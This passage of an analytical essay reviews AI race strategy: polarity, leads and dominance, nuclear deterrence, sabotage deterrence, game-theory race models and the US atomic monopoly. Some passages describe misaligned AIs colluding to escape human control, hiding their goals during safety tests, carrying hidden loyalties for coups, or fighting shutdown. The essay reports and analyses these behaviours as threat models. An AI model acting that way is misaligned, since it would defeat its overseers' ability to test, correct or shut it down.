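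Competition could also harm people without a war. An AI that spends resources on human welfare might lose ground to one that spends everything on growth. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the same pressure on companies and governments.

But rivals also have reasons not to fight. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, argues that the strong don't take everything from the weak today because conquest is expensive and enslaving people destroys much of the value of their work. An AI would gain more from conquest because it could copy itself onto captured computers. AIs might, however, be better than people at making peace. If the weaker of two AIs held 30% of their combined resources, the stronger one could rewrite its own goals to spend up to 30% of the total on the weaker one's aims.

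The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein reject the idea that one superintelligence would be safer than several. In *The Polarity Problem*, they imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single superintelligence would then give humanity only a 10% chance of safety. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people could have some influence as members of an alliance, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold this view tentatively, because people could die as bystanders if the superintelligences kept fighting.

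Their thought experiment leaves open whether humanity needs only one aligned system or needs every system to be aligned. The table compares one system with ten, assuming that each system's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Chance that each system is aligned | The only system is aligned | At least one of ten is aligned | All ten are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | One in 10 billion |
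| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |

Ten systems are much safer than one if a single aligned system can protect people from all the others, but much more dangerous if any misaligned system could kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus. Having several powers is therefore safest when defence is easier than attack and the aligned systems have a good share of the resources.

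The systems' alignment would probably not be independent either, because companies train AI in similar ways and copy one another's methods. A flaw in one system may well be present in the rest. In the extreme case, where all ten are aligned or all ten are misaligned, having ten gives no more protection than having one.

Misaligned systems with different goals might also cooperate against people, as they do in the race ending, because they share an interest in escaping human control. They wouldn't need to trust each other. In the slowdown ending, the two AIs enforce their bargain by designing a new AI whose first priority is to uphold it, along with chips that can run only that AI.

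This possibility weakens both the first premise and the argument in *The Polarity Problem*. Superintelligences that can make binding deals have less reason to fight, but people benefit only if they have something to bargain with or an aligned system bargains for them. The first premise is plausible for automated armies under human command but much less certain for superintelligences.

### Whether a head start becomes dominance

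In the growth models described earlier, faster self-improvement turns a six-month lead into a much larger gap in capability. But even a large gap might not let the leader dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that whoever reaches a certain level can dominate everyone below it, including a rival just one level behind. The leader might instead need to be many levels ahead, such as at level 30 when its rival is at level 15.

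Followers can keep the gap small by training their own models on the answers of the leader's model, or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can keep out the most capable states. In 2025 experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3. The leader would also need time to turn intelligence into weapons, because military strength depends on large numbers of drones and other equipment.

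The contest may also be closer than it was in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) says that several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. In its scenario, two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the problem as a race between an attack and a defence. Let L be the second AI's lag behind the first. The first AI needs time A to prepare an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival, and the second needs time D to prepare a defence. The first AI becomes the only power if

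A < L + D

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind the first and needs 3 days to prepare its defence. It is safe from day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late. If it is 60 days behind, its defence is not ready until day 63, and the same attack succeeds.

Takeoff time drops out of the formula because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. A fast takeoff therefore favours a single winner only if it changes one of the other quantities, for example by making attacks quicker to prepare.

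Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give tentative reasons to expect attacks to take less time than defences, and less time than the second AI needs to catch up. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. In one of their illustrations, where the second AI lags by months but attacks and defences take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. They think a single winner is quite likely, though they would prefer several powers.

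However, the model assumes that an attack exists that would permanently disable any undefended rival. Whether such an attack exists is the main point in dispute when the rival is a nuclear-armed state.

### Whether the leader could stop a nuclear-armed rival

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, is unsure whether he is right, but points out that the first country to do this would quickly become the only nuclear power and could dictate terms to everyone else. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though the Aztecs had no way to destroy Spanish cities.

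The political scientist James Fearon argues in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that superintelligence is unlikely to overcome this difficulty. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, because it could destroy some of the invader's cities even while losing the war. AI could therefore make a country enormously rich without enabling it to conquer a nuclear power.

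AI might take away a state's ability to strike back by destroying all its weapons at once, by disabling the networks that command them or by shooting down its missiles. Rodriguez discussed these three possibilities with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Fearon has an answer to each:

- **Destroying the weapons.** The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its odds. The defender could make the task harder with decoys.
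- **Disabling the command networks.** States can isolate these networks from outside connections. A successful cyberattack would probably be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.
- **Shooting down the missiles.** A state could deliver its bombs in other ways. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, and a state could also smuggle small devices into the enemy's cities in advance.

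Fearon makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which would defeat almost any defence. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against feeling safe, but a government that plans to rely on its lead needs good reason to believe that a disarming attack would work, and the objection does not provide one.

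Fearon's argument is weaker when the leader is an AI acting for itself, a danger he says he has no considered view on. The threat of losing cities deters a government, but it might not deter an AI that cares only about its own hardware. An AI also might not need to defeat the weapons. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the AIs gain control without destroying a nuclear arsenal, because the people in charge of the weapons have come to depend on AI advice.

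Rivals might also attack a leader because they wrongly believed it could dominate them. Brundage warns that a state might feel overwhelming pressure to strike first if it thought an enemy was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. The Cold War rivals had years to develop rules and hotlines, but AI could change the balance of power within weeks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* begins with the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, with either the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power.

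Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a state seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion could make leaders willing to take similar risks. Many of the most advanced chips also come from Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over anyway.

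The leader argument therefore has a problem with timing, because rivals could attack before the leader becomes dominant. The more convincing the evidence that a lead will bring dominance, the more reason they have to do so. A leader could reduce this danger by hiding its progress, but then its rivals would have to assume that it was close to dominance. If governments accepted Fearon's view, they would have less reason to race or attack.

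### The danger of a leader that nobody can stop

If a leader does get far ahead and stops its rivals peacefully, the outcome depends on whether the leader is safe. Bostrom warned that when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too, because "All the eggs are in one basket." A badly governed country today may fall behind its neighbours, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

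A misaligned AI that became the only power could do whatever it liked with people. Several misaligned AIs could be just as deadly, but they might obstruct one another or need human allies. A system that is about to become the only power therefore needs to pass a stricter safety test than one product among many.

Aligning an AI would not settle whom it obeys. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), considers how the head of an AI project, a head of state or military officials might use AI to seize power. According to Fearon's summary, such people could create an AI workforce loyal only to them, or give AI systems hidden loyalties to one person that are hard to detect. They might also control armies of robots and drones. A conventional coup, by contrast, needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot.

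Success in alignment could make this danger worse, because a coup leader needs an AI that reliably obeys. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if we learned that a takeover by misaligned AI was unrealistic, this might raise the probability of catastrophic misuse by humans. Fearon argues that if AI really gave its owner godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

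Checks within the leading group could partly replace competition from outside. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few members of the committee in charge fantasize about taking over the world. Every member can read every other member's conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot in secret. People can also read the AI's reasoning, which makes its loyalties much harder to hide. These measures are simple, but the group has to adopt them while several people still share control, because someone with sole command of a superintelligence would have no reason to agree to them.

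The fourth premise is therefore the hardest to establish in advance. Even a leader with good intentions might misjudge its AI, and power could later pass to someone worse.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to avoid having a leader. They warned that racing states might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Rendall and colleagues quote the paper's comparison of such a race to "global Russian roulette".

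Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction, modelled on the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, by covert sabotage or open cyberattacks if possible, and by physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none will try to build superintelligence.

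The plan to deter rivals by threatening sabotage uses the fear of dominance to hold everyone back, whereas the leader argument requires rivals to accept being dominated. The two plans can't both work. If rivals can reliably sabotage the leading project, nobody can get far enough ahead to stop the others, and if they can't, the threat of sabotage won't deter a determined leader.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could allow more time for safety work but doubt it could last. Destroying a data centre does not destroy the ideas behind an AI system. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to make progress without huge data centres, and their rivals will have fewer obvious targets.

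Sabotage might also fail when states need it. Few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars between states skilled at them, and AI could make the leading projects more secure. If only missiles would work, a mistaken belief about what was happening in one data centre could lead to nuclear war. Every government would also have to understand the threat of attack in advance, and a government that thought superintelligence was hype would not expect anyone to bomb its data centres over it.

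States that had to police one another would also want AI that could defeat powerful opponents, and training AI to do this might encourage it to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an open race would be more likely to cause nuclear escalation. Deterrence is therefore more promising as a short-term way to discourage a reckless project than as a permanent arrangement.

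### A coalition as the leader

Kokotajlo's team now recommends cooperation. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Rodriguez and Cox write that superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solved alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly.

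A coalition that could enforce such rules on everyone would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even though it would not be a single company or state. Bostrom suggested that a singleton formed before anyone had a decisive advantage might share the benefits more fairly. Such a coalition would also avoid the weakest part of the argument for a single leader, because nobody would have to disarm a nuclear power or depend on a rival's goodwill after losing a race.

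The coalition's main problem would be cheating. Brundage thinks inspectors could detect large violations, since only a few companies make advanced chips and big data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could account for most of the world's computing power and try to keep the remainder small. Checking what a chip is doing is much harder than checking where it is, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. The coalition would have to solve alignment before then, or keep extending its inspections to smaller and more ordinary computers.

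## What game theory says about races and leads

Rivals might hold back without a leader or an inspector to make them, if they had nothing to gain by racing. Game theory can show when that would be true. A model lists each party's options and how much that party values each result. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. The results hold only as far as real companies and governments resemble the parties in the model.

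### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of developers who skimp on safety to get ahead. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

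A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. That would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

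s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

The leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and the lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A leader that chose a safety level of 0.8 in the second case would lose, because the follower could win with a safety level of 0.5 and expect a higher payoff than the 0.4 it would get from standing aside.

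### More rivals and more information

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because, with more teams in the same range of capabilities, the best two are usually closer together. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), where µ is the maximum capability, set to 1 in the table.

| Teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
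| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% |

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

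A more surprising finding is that information can make the race more dangerous. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

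Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. Learning about rivals can increase or reduce the danger. Teams that discover they are close will cut safety to win, while teams that discover a wide gap have less reason to. The effect of discovering a close race is stronger in the second row, and the effect of discovering a wide gap is stronger in the third.

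In this model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only raises a state's chance of winning. With almost no luck, the paper's solution becomes the formula min(1, Δ/e). With enough luck, public information becomes safer than private information. In the paper's illustration, this happens when a score 0.1 higher than the rival's wins less than about 65% of the time.

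### Choosing a speed while safety catches up

The teams in these models choose their safety level once, but real developers can watch one another and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability A is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

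Let D be the distance of the more capable firm above the threshold. There is no risk while D is zero or less. Above the threshold, disaster can strike at any moment, at a hazard rate λ(D) that stays level or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain too capable until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

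e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

and firm 2 earns the same with the subscripts swapped. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind always races to catch up.

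The condition for pacing is easiest to derive when the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose that the firms are level and exactly on the threshold, and that they discount future profits at rate r. Per unit of current profit, the two patterns are worth

Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from speed 1 to speed g. If this condition holds, pacing is an equilibrium.

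Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The examples in the table also set r at 3.

| Hazard | What is an equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | At 0.3, racing is worth 0.43 and pacing 0.40 |
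| 0.5 to 1 | Both | At 0.9, racing is worth 0.34 and pacing 0.40 |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing | At 1.2, racing is worth 0.31 and pacing 0.40 |

When the hazard varies with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival races on. It should slow down only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three regions in a much simpler game, where players choose between always developing safely and never doing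 so. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium if its risk of losing everything is below 51.5%, safe and unsafe play are both equilibria from there up to 92.1%, and safe play is the only equilibrium above that.

These cutoffs are high. If the unit of time in the pacing example is a year, the firms would race at any hazard below 0.5, which corresponds to a 39% chance of disaster within a year. The values of α and β are only illustrative, but the cutoff is high because the firms count only their own lost profits, and that reason is general. They would pace at lower risks if they also counted losses to the rest of society.

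Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms then give up little growth by moving at the speed of safety. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, the racing equilibrium remains even when safety progresses at nearly full speed.

A leader in this model knows that its rival will race until it catches up. Depending on how far safety is behind, the leader may wait immediately, race a little further and then wait, or race forever. Waiting uses up the lead, so on the threshold, with g = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 is gone after 0.2 units of time. The leader also can't use the wait to speed up safety research, because the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do.

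### Hidden progress and trust

Companies use their newest systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag L between developing a capability and releasing it. In their model, a new capability brings in profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is released. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react.

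In the middle region, firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 at a constant hazard of 0.9 and 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7. If the unit is a year, that is about seven months and ten weeks. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. The lag stops mattering above the upper cutoff, because a firm would pace even against a racing rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased systems.

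This is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models are about different information. In a race run only once, a team that learns a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners. But when teams quickly learn that a rival has broken its restraint, the rival gains less from cheating, so restraint is easier to keep.

Quick detection can still backfire. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can never restart once they stop. Each firm learns of its rival's decision to stop only after a delay, and suspects that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. Somewhat faster detection makes waiting for confirmation more attractive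 and can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, but even faster detection restores it.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a ban on superintelligence often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if governments think losing control of superintelligence would not be very harmful.

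In their model two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, a figure they base on surveys of experts. If a pausing state wins, there is no such chance. Four variables determine what each state should do:

- The **capability gap** (Δ) is the leader's advantage over the follower.
- The **winner's advantage** (W) is how much better it is to win than to have the rival win safely. It runs from 0 to 1.
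- The **cost of losing control** (C) is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- **Uncertainty** (σ) is high when the more capable state could easily lose.

A safe victory is therefore worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. The leader's chance of winning, if both states make the same choice, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

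Take two evenly matched states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, so each can expect 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time and can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival races, pausing makes sense only when that ratio is above about 8.9, because the pausing state would win only 18% of the time and would still suffer from any catastrophe the rival caused.

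Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. It is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to race, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. The table adds the capability gap.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | Both race | Both may race or both may pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
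|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | Never | C below 3.9 | C above 3.9 |

More luck and a smaller prize both make pausing easier. For evenly matched states, doubling the luck parameter σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the prize W to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

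The word "pause" is misleading here. In the formulas, two pausing states are still competing, and one of them eventually gets a completely safe superintelligence. This is really a promise to build it only when it is safe, and it is much more attractive than never building it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on LessWrong, uses a simpler game in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Suppose that doom is R times as bad as victory is good. A side should then hold back alongside its rival if it thinks the probability of doom is above

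1 / (1 + R)

If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. For a 15% risk to reach the threshold, doom has to be at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. In the moratorium model, 1.6 times is enough at the same risk when the states are evenly matched, partly because states that pause can still expect to win something.

Both games show how much depends on the cost of a catastrophe, which the model in *Racing to the Precipice* keeps low. There, a disaster is never worse than the victory of a complete enemy. If a disaster is instead worth −C, the same derivation gives a safety level of

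s = min(1, Δ(1 + C)/e)

With a lead of 0.3, enmity of 1 and C = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. Fear of a disaster can therefore reduce the risk, just as a larger lead can.

Roussel and colleagues think the fear is growing. They cite the expert warnings of 2023, polls, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since then. But a government gives up far less by setting up a safety institute than by forgoing a chance of supremacy, so the institutes are weak evidence that C has passed the threshold in the minds of American and Chinese leaders.

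### What a large lead does

These results partly support the argument for a single leader. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes every precaution if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. In the moratorium model, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 pauses even if its rival races.

The same lead makes the follower less willing to hold back. Suppose C is 2 in the moratorium model. Evenly matched states can agree to pause, which removes the risk. If one state is ahead by 0.1, the follower races, the leader responds by racing, and the risk is 15%. If the lead is 0.3, the leader pauses and usually wins, and the risk is about 3%. A small lead can therefore be riskier than none, and a state that starts level has to pass through a small lead to build a large one.

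The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study with human players, suggests that real people react similarly to being behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the effect of a gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are moderately hostile, the weaker one does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are bitter enemies, a larger gap increases the danger, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version.

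Today's leads may be useful but are not enormous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. If the leader stopped, its rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leader could delay for about a year without falling behind. The catch-up time is longer than the lead, presumably because the rival would progress more slowly than the leader did.

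The larger problem is that the prize for leading also makes the parties race. *Racing to the Precipice* models the prize as enmity, and doubling the enmity doubles the lead needed for the same safety. In the moratorium model, the prize is the winner's advantage, and when it rises, a state must consider a catastrophe worse than before to be willing to pause. In the pacing model, the incentive to race comes from α, a firm's gain from its own capability. Raising α raises both cutoffs, so the firms keep racing at higher hazards. If a leader could dominate its rivals, as some people want, the prize would be very large. Whether a lead would bring dominance is disputed, but the belief that it would is enough to drive a race.

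Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong this effect could be. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while labs under a common rule take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. Averaged over two methods of calculation, competition for the prize explains 65% of that difference. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates.

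Gan takes the 75% assumption from an AI Futures Project example. With 25% instead, the prize explains 44%. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that the racing labs would match an assumed speed. The results therefore show how much harm a race could do if it is already as fast and dangerous as the AI Futures Project fears.

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the racing risk only from 75% to about 54%. Labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, they would publish late and keep some results secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

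Having a lead is also different from trying to get one. *Racing to the Precipice* assigns capabilities at random before the game starts, so its formula for the leader's safety leaves out the risks a team takes to get ahead. Merging the top two teams could widen the lead without rushing development, but a team that plans to outpace everyone has to get through the risks of rushing first.

### What the models leave out

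In all three main models, the AI makes no choices. It either works or causes a disaster, with odds that depend on what the developers do. A misaligned AI could change those odds by hiding its goals during tests, leading a developer to believe it had reached a safety level of 0.9 when the true level was much lower.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the AI as a player. Human authorities either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Conflict is the only equilibrium if the AI expects to do better by fighting, but if it expects to do worse, it cooperates with people who trust it. This game has only one human side. With two rival states, an AI might encourage the race or make a deal with the other side's AI, as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis of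 the race "drastically incomplete" if it ignores the possibility that a superintelligence could end up in charge.

The models also treat each state or company as a single actor with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues note that the governing party in the United States must consider the next election. Individual leaders may also have private reasons to hurry. One reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that, for leaders, getting superintelligence soon could determine whether they die of old age or live almost indefinitely.

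Most of the models end when someone wins the race and leave out what the losers do next. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the risk as well. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it alone bears the burden of its caution while its rival shares the benefit.

Mistakes about capabilities could be just as important. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can't count AI as they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A secret cyberattack might also have weakened one side without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a confrontation expecting to win. *Racing to the Precipice* includes teams that don't know what the capabilities are, but none that are confidently wrong about them.

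The parties in these models are also never wrong about the danger. Suppose two states agree that doom would be 9 times as bad as victory would be good, so each should join the other in holding back if it puts the risk above 10%. One estimates the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. The first wants a mutual pause, but the second expects to gain by building superintelligence whatever the first does, so there is no mutual pause. If the true risk is 20%, both states face it.

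## What two real rivalries show

Two rivalries offer some evidence of what real leaders do with a lead, which the models can't show. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in 2026 competing AI companies tried to slow down together. Two cases are far too few to estimate a probability, but they can refute a general claim, such as that a party several years ahead will stop its rivals.

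### A four-year lead

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever built, and no AI developer has had a comparable lead.

The US nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. In *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), the historian David Alan Rosenberg used declassified records to show that the United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready for use, and assembling one took 39 men about two days.

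In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that if the Air Force dropped 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The American lead in atomic weapons was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage.

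### The Baruch Plan and the threat of force

The American government first tried to replace its monopoly on atomic bombs with an international agreement. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would not have to work out whether a national plant was secretly making bombs.

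Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. Each plan put the main risk on the other side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

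The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. A fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project within weeks of Hiroshima.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly more forcefully. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he argued for an international government with sole control of atomic weapons. He wanted the United States and its allies to press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war, which is an early version of the leader argument. Russell expected the Soviet Union to give way. In a 1959 BBC interview, he conceded that nobody can make such a threat unless they are prepared to have their bluff called.

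Truman never made the threat. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he supplied the city by air. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. In a 1950 policy paper, NSC-68, his advisers rejected a preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because they doubted it would force a surrender.

The American monopoly did not stop even an ally from building its own bomb. Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had helped build the first bombs, and Britain tested its own in 1952. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and the world's stockpile eventually reached about 70,000 warheads.

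### How far the comparison with AI holds

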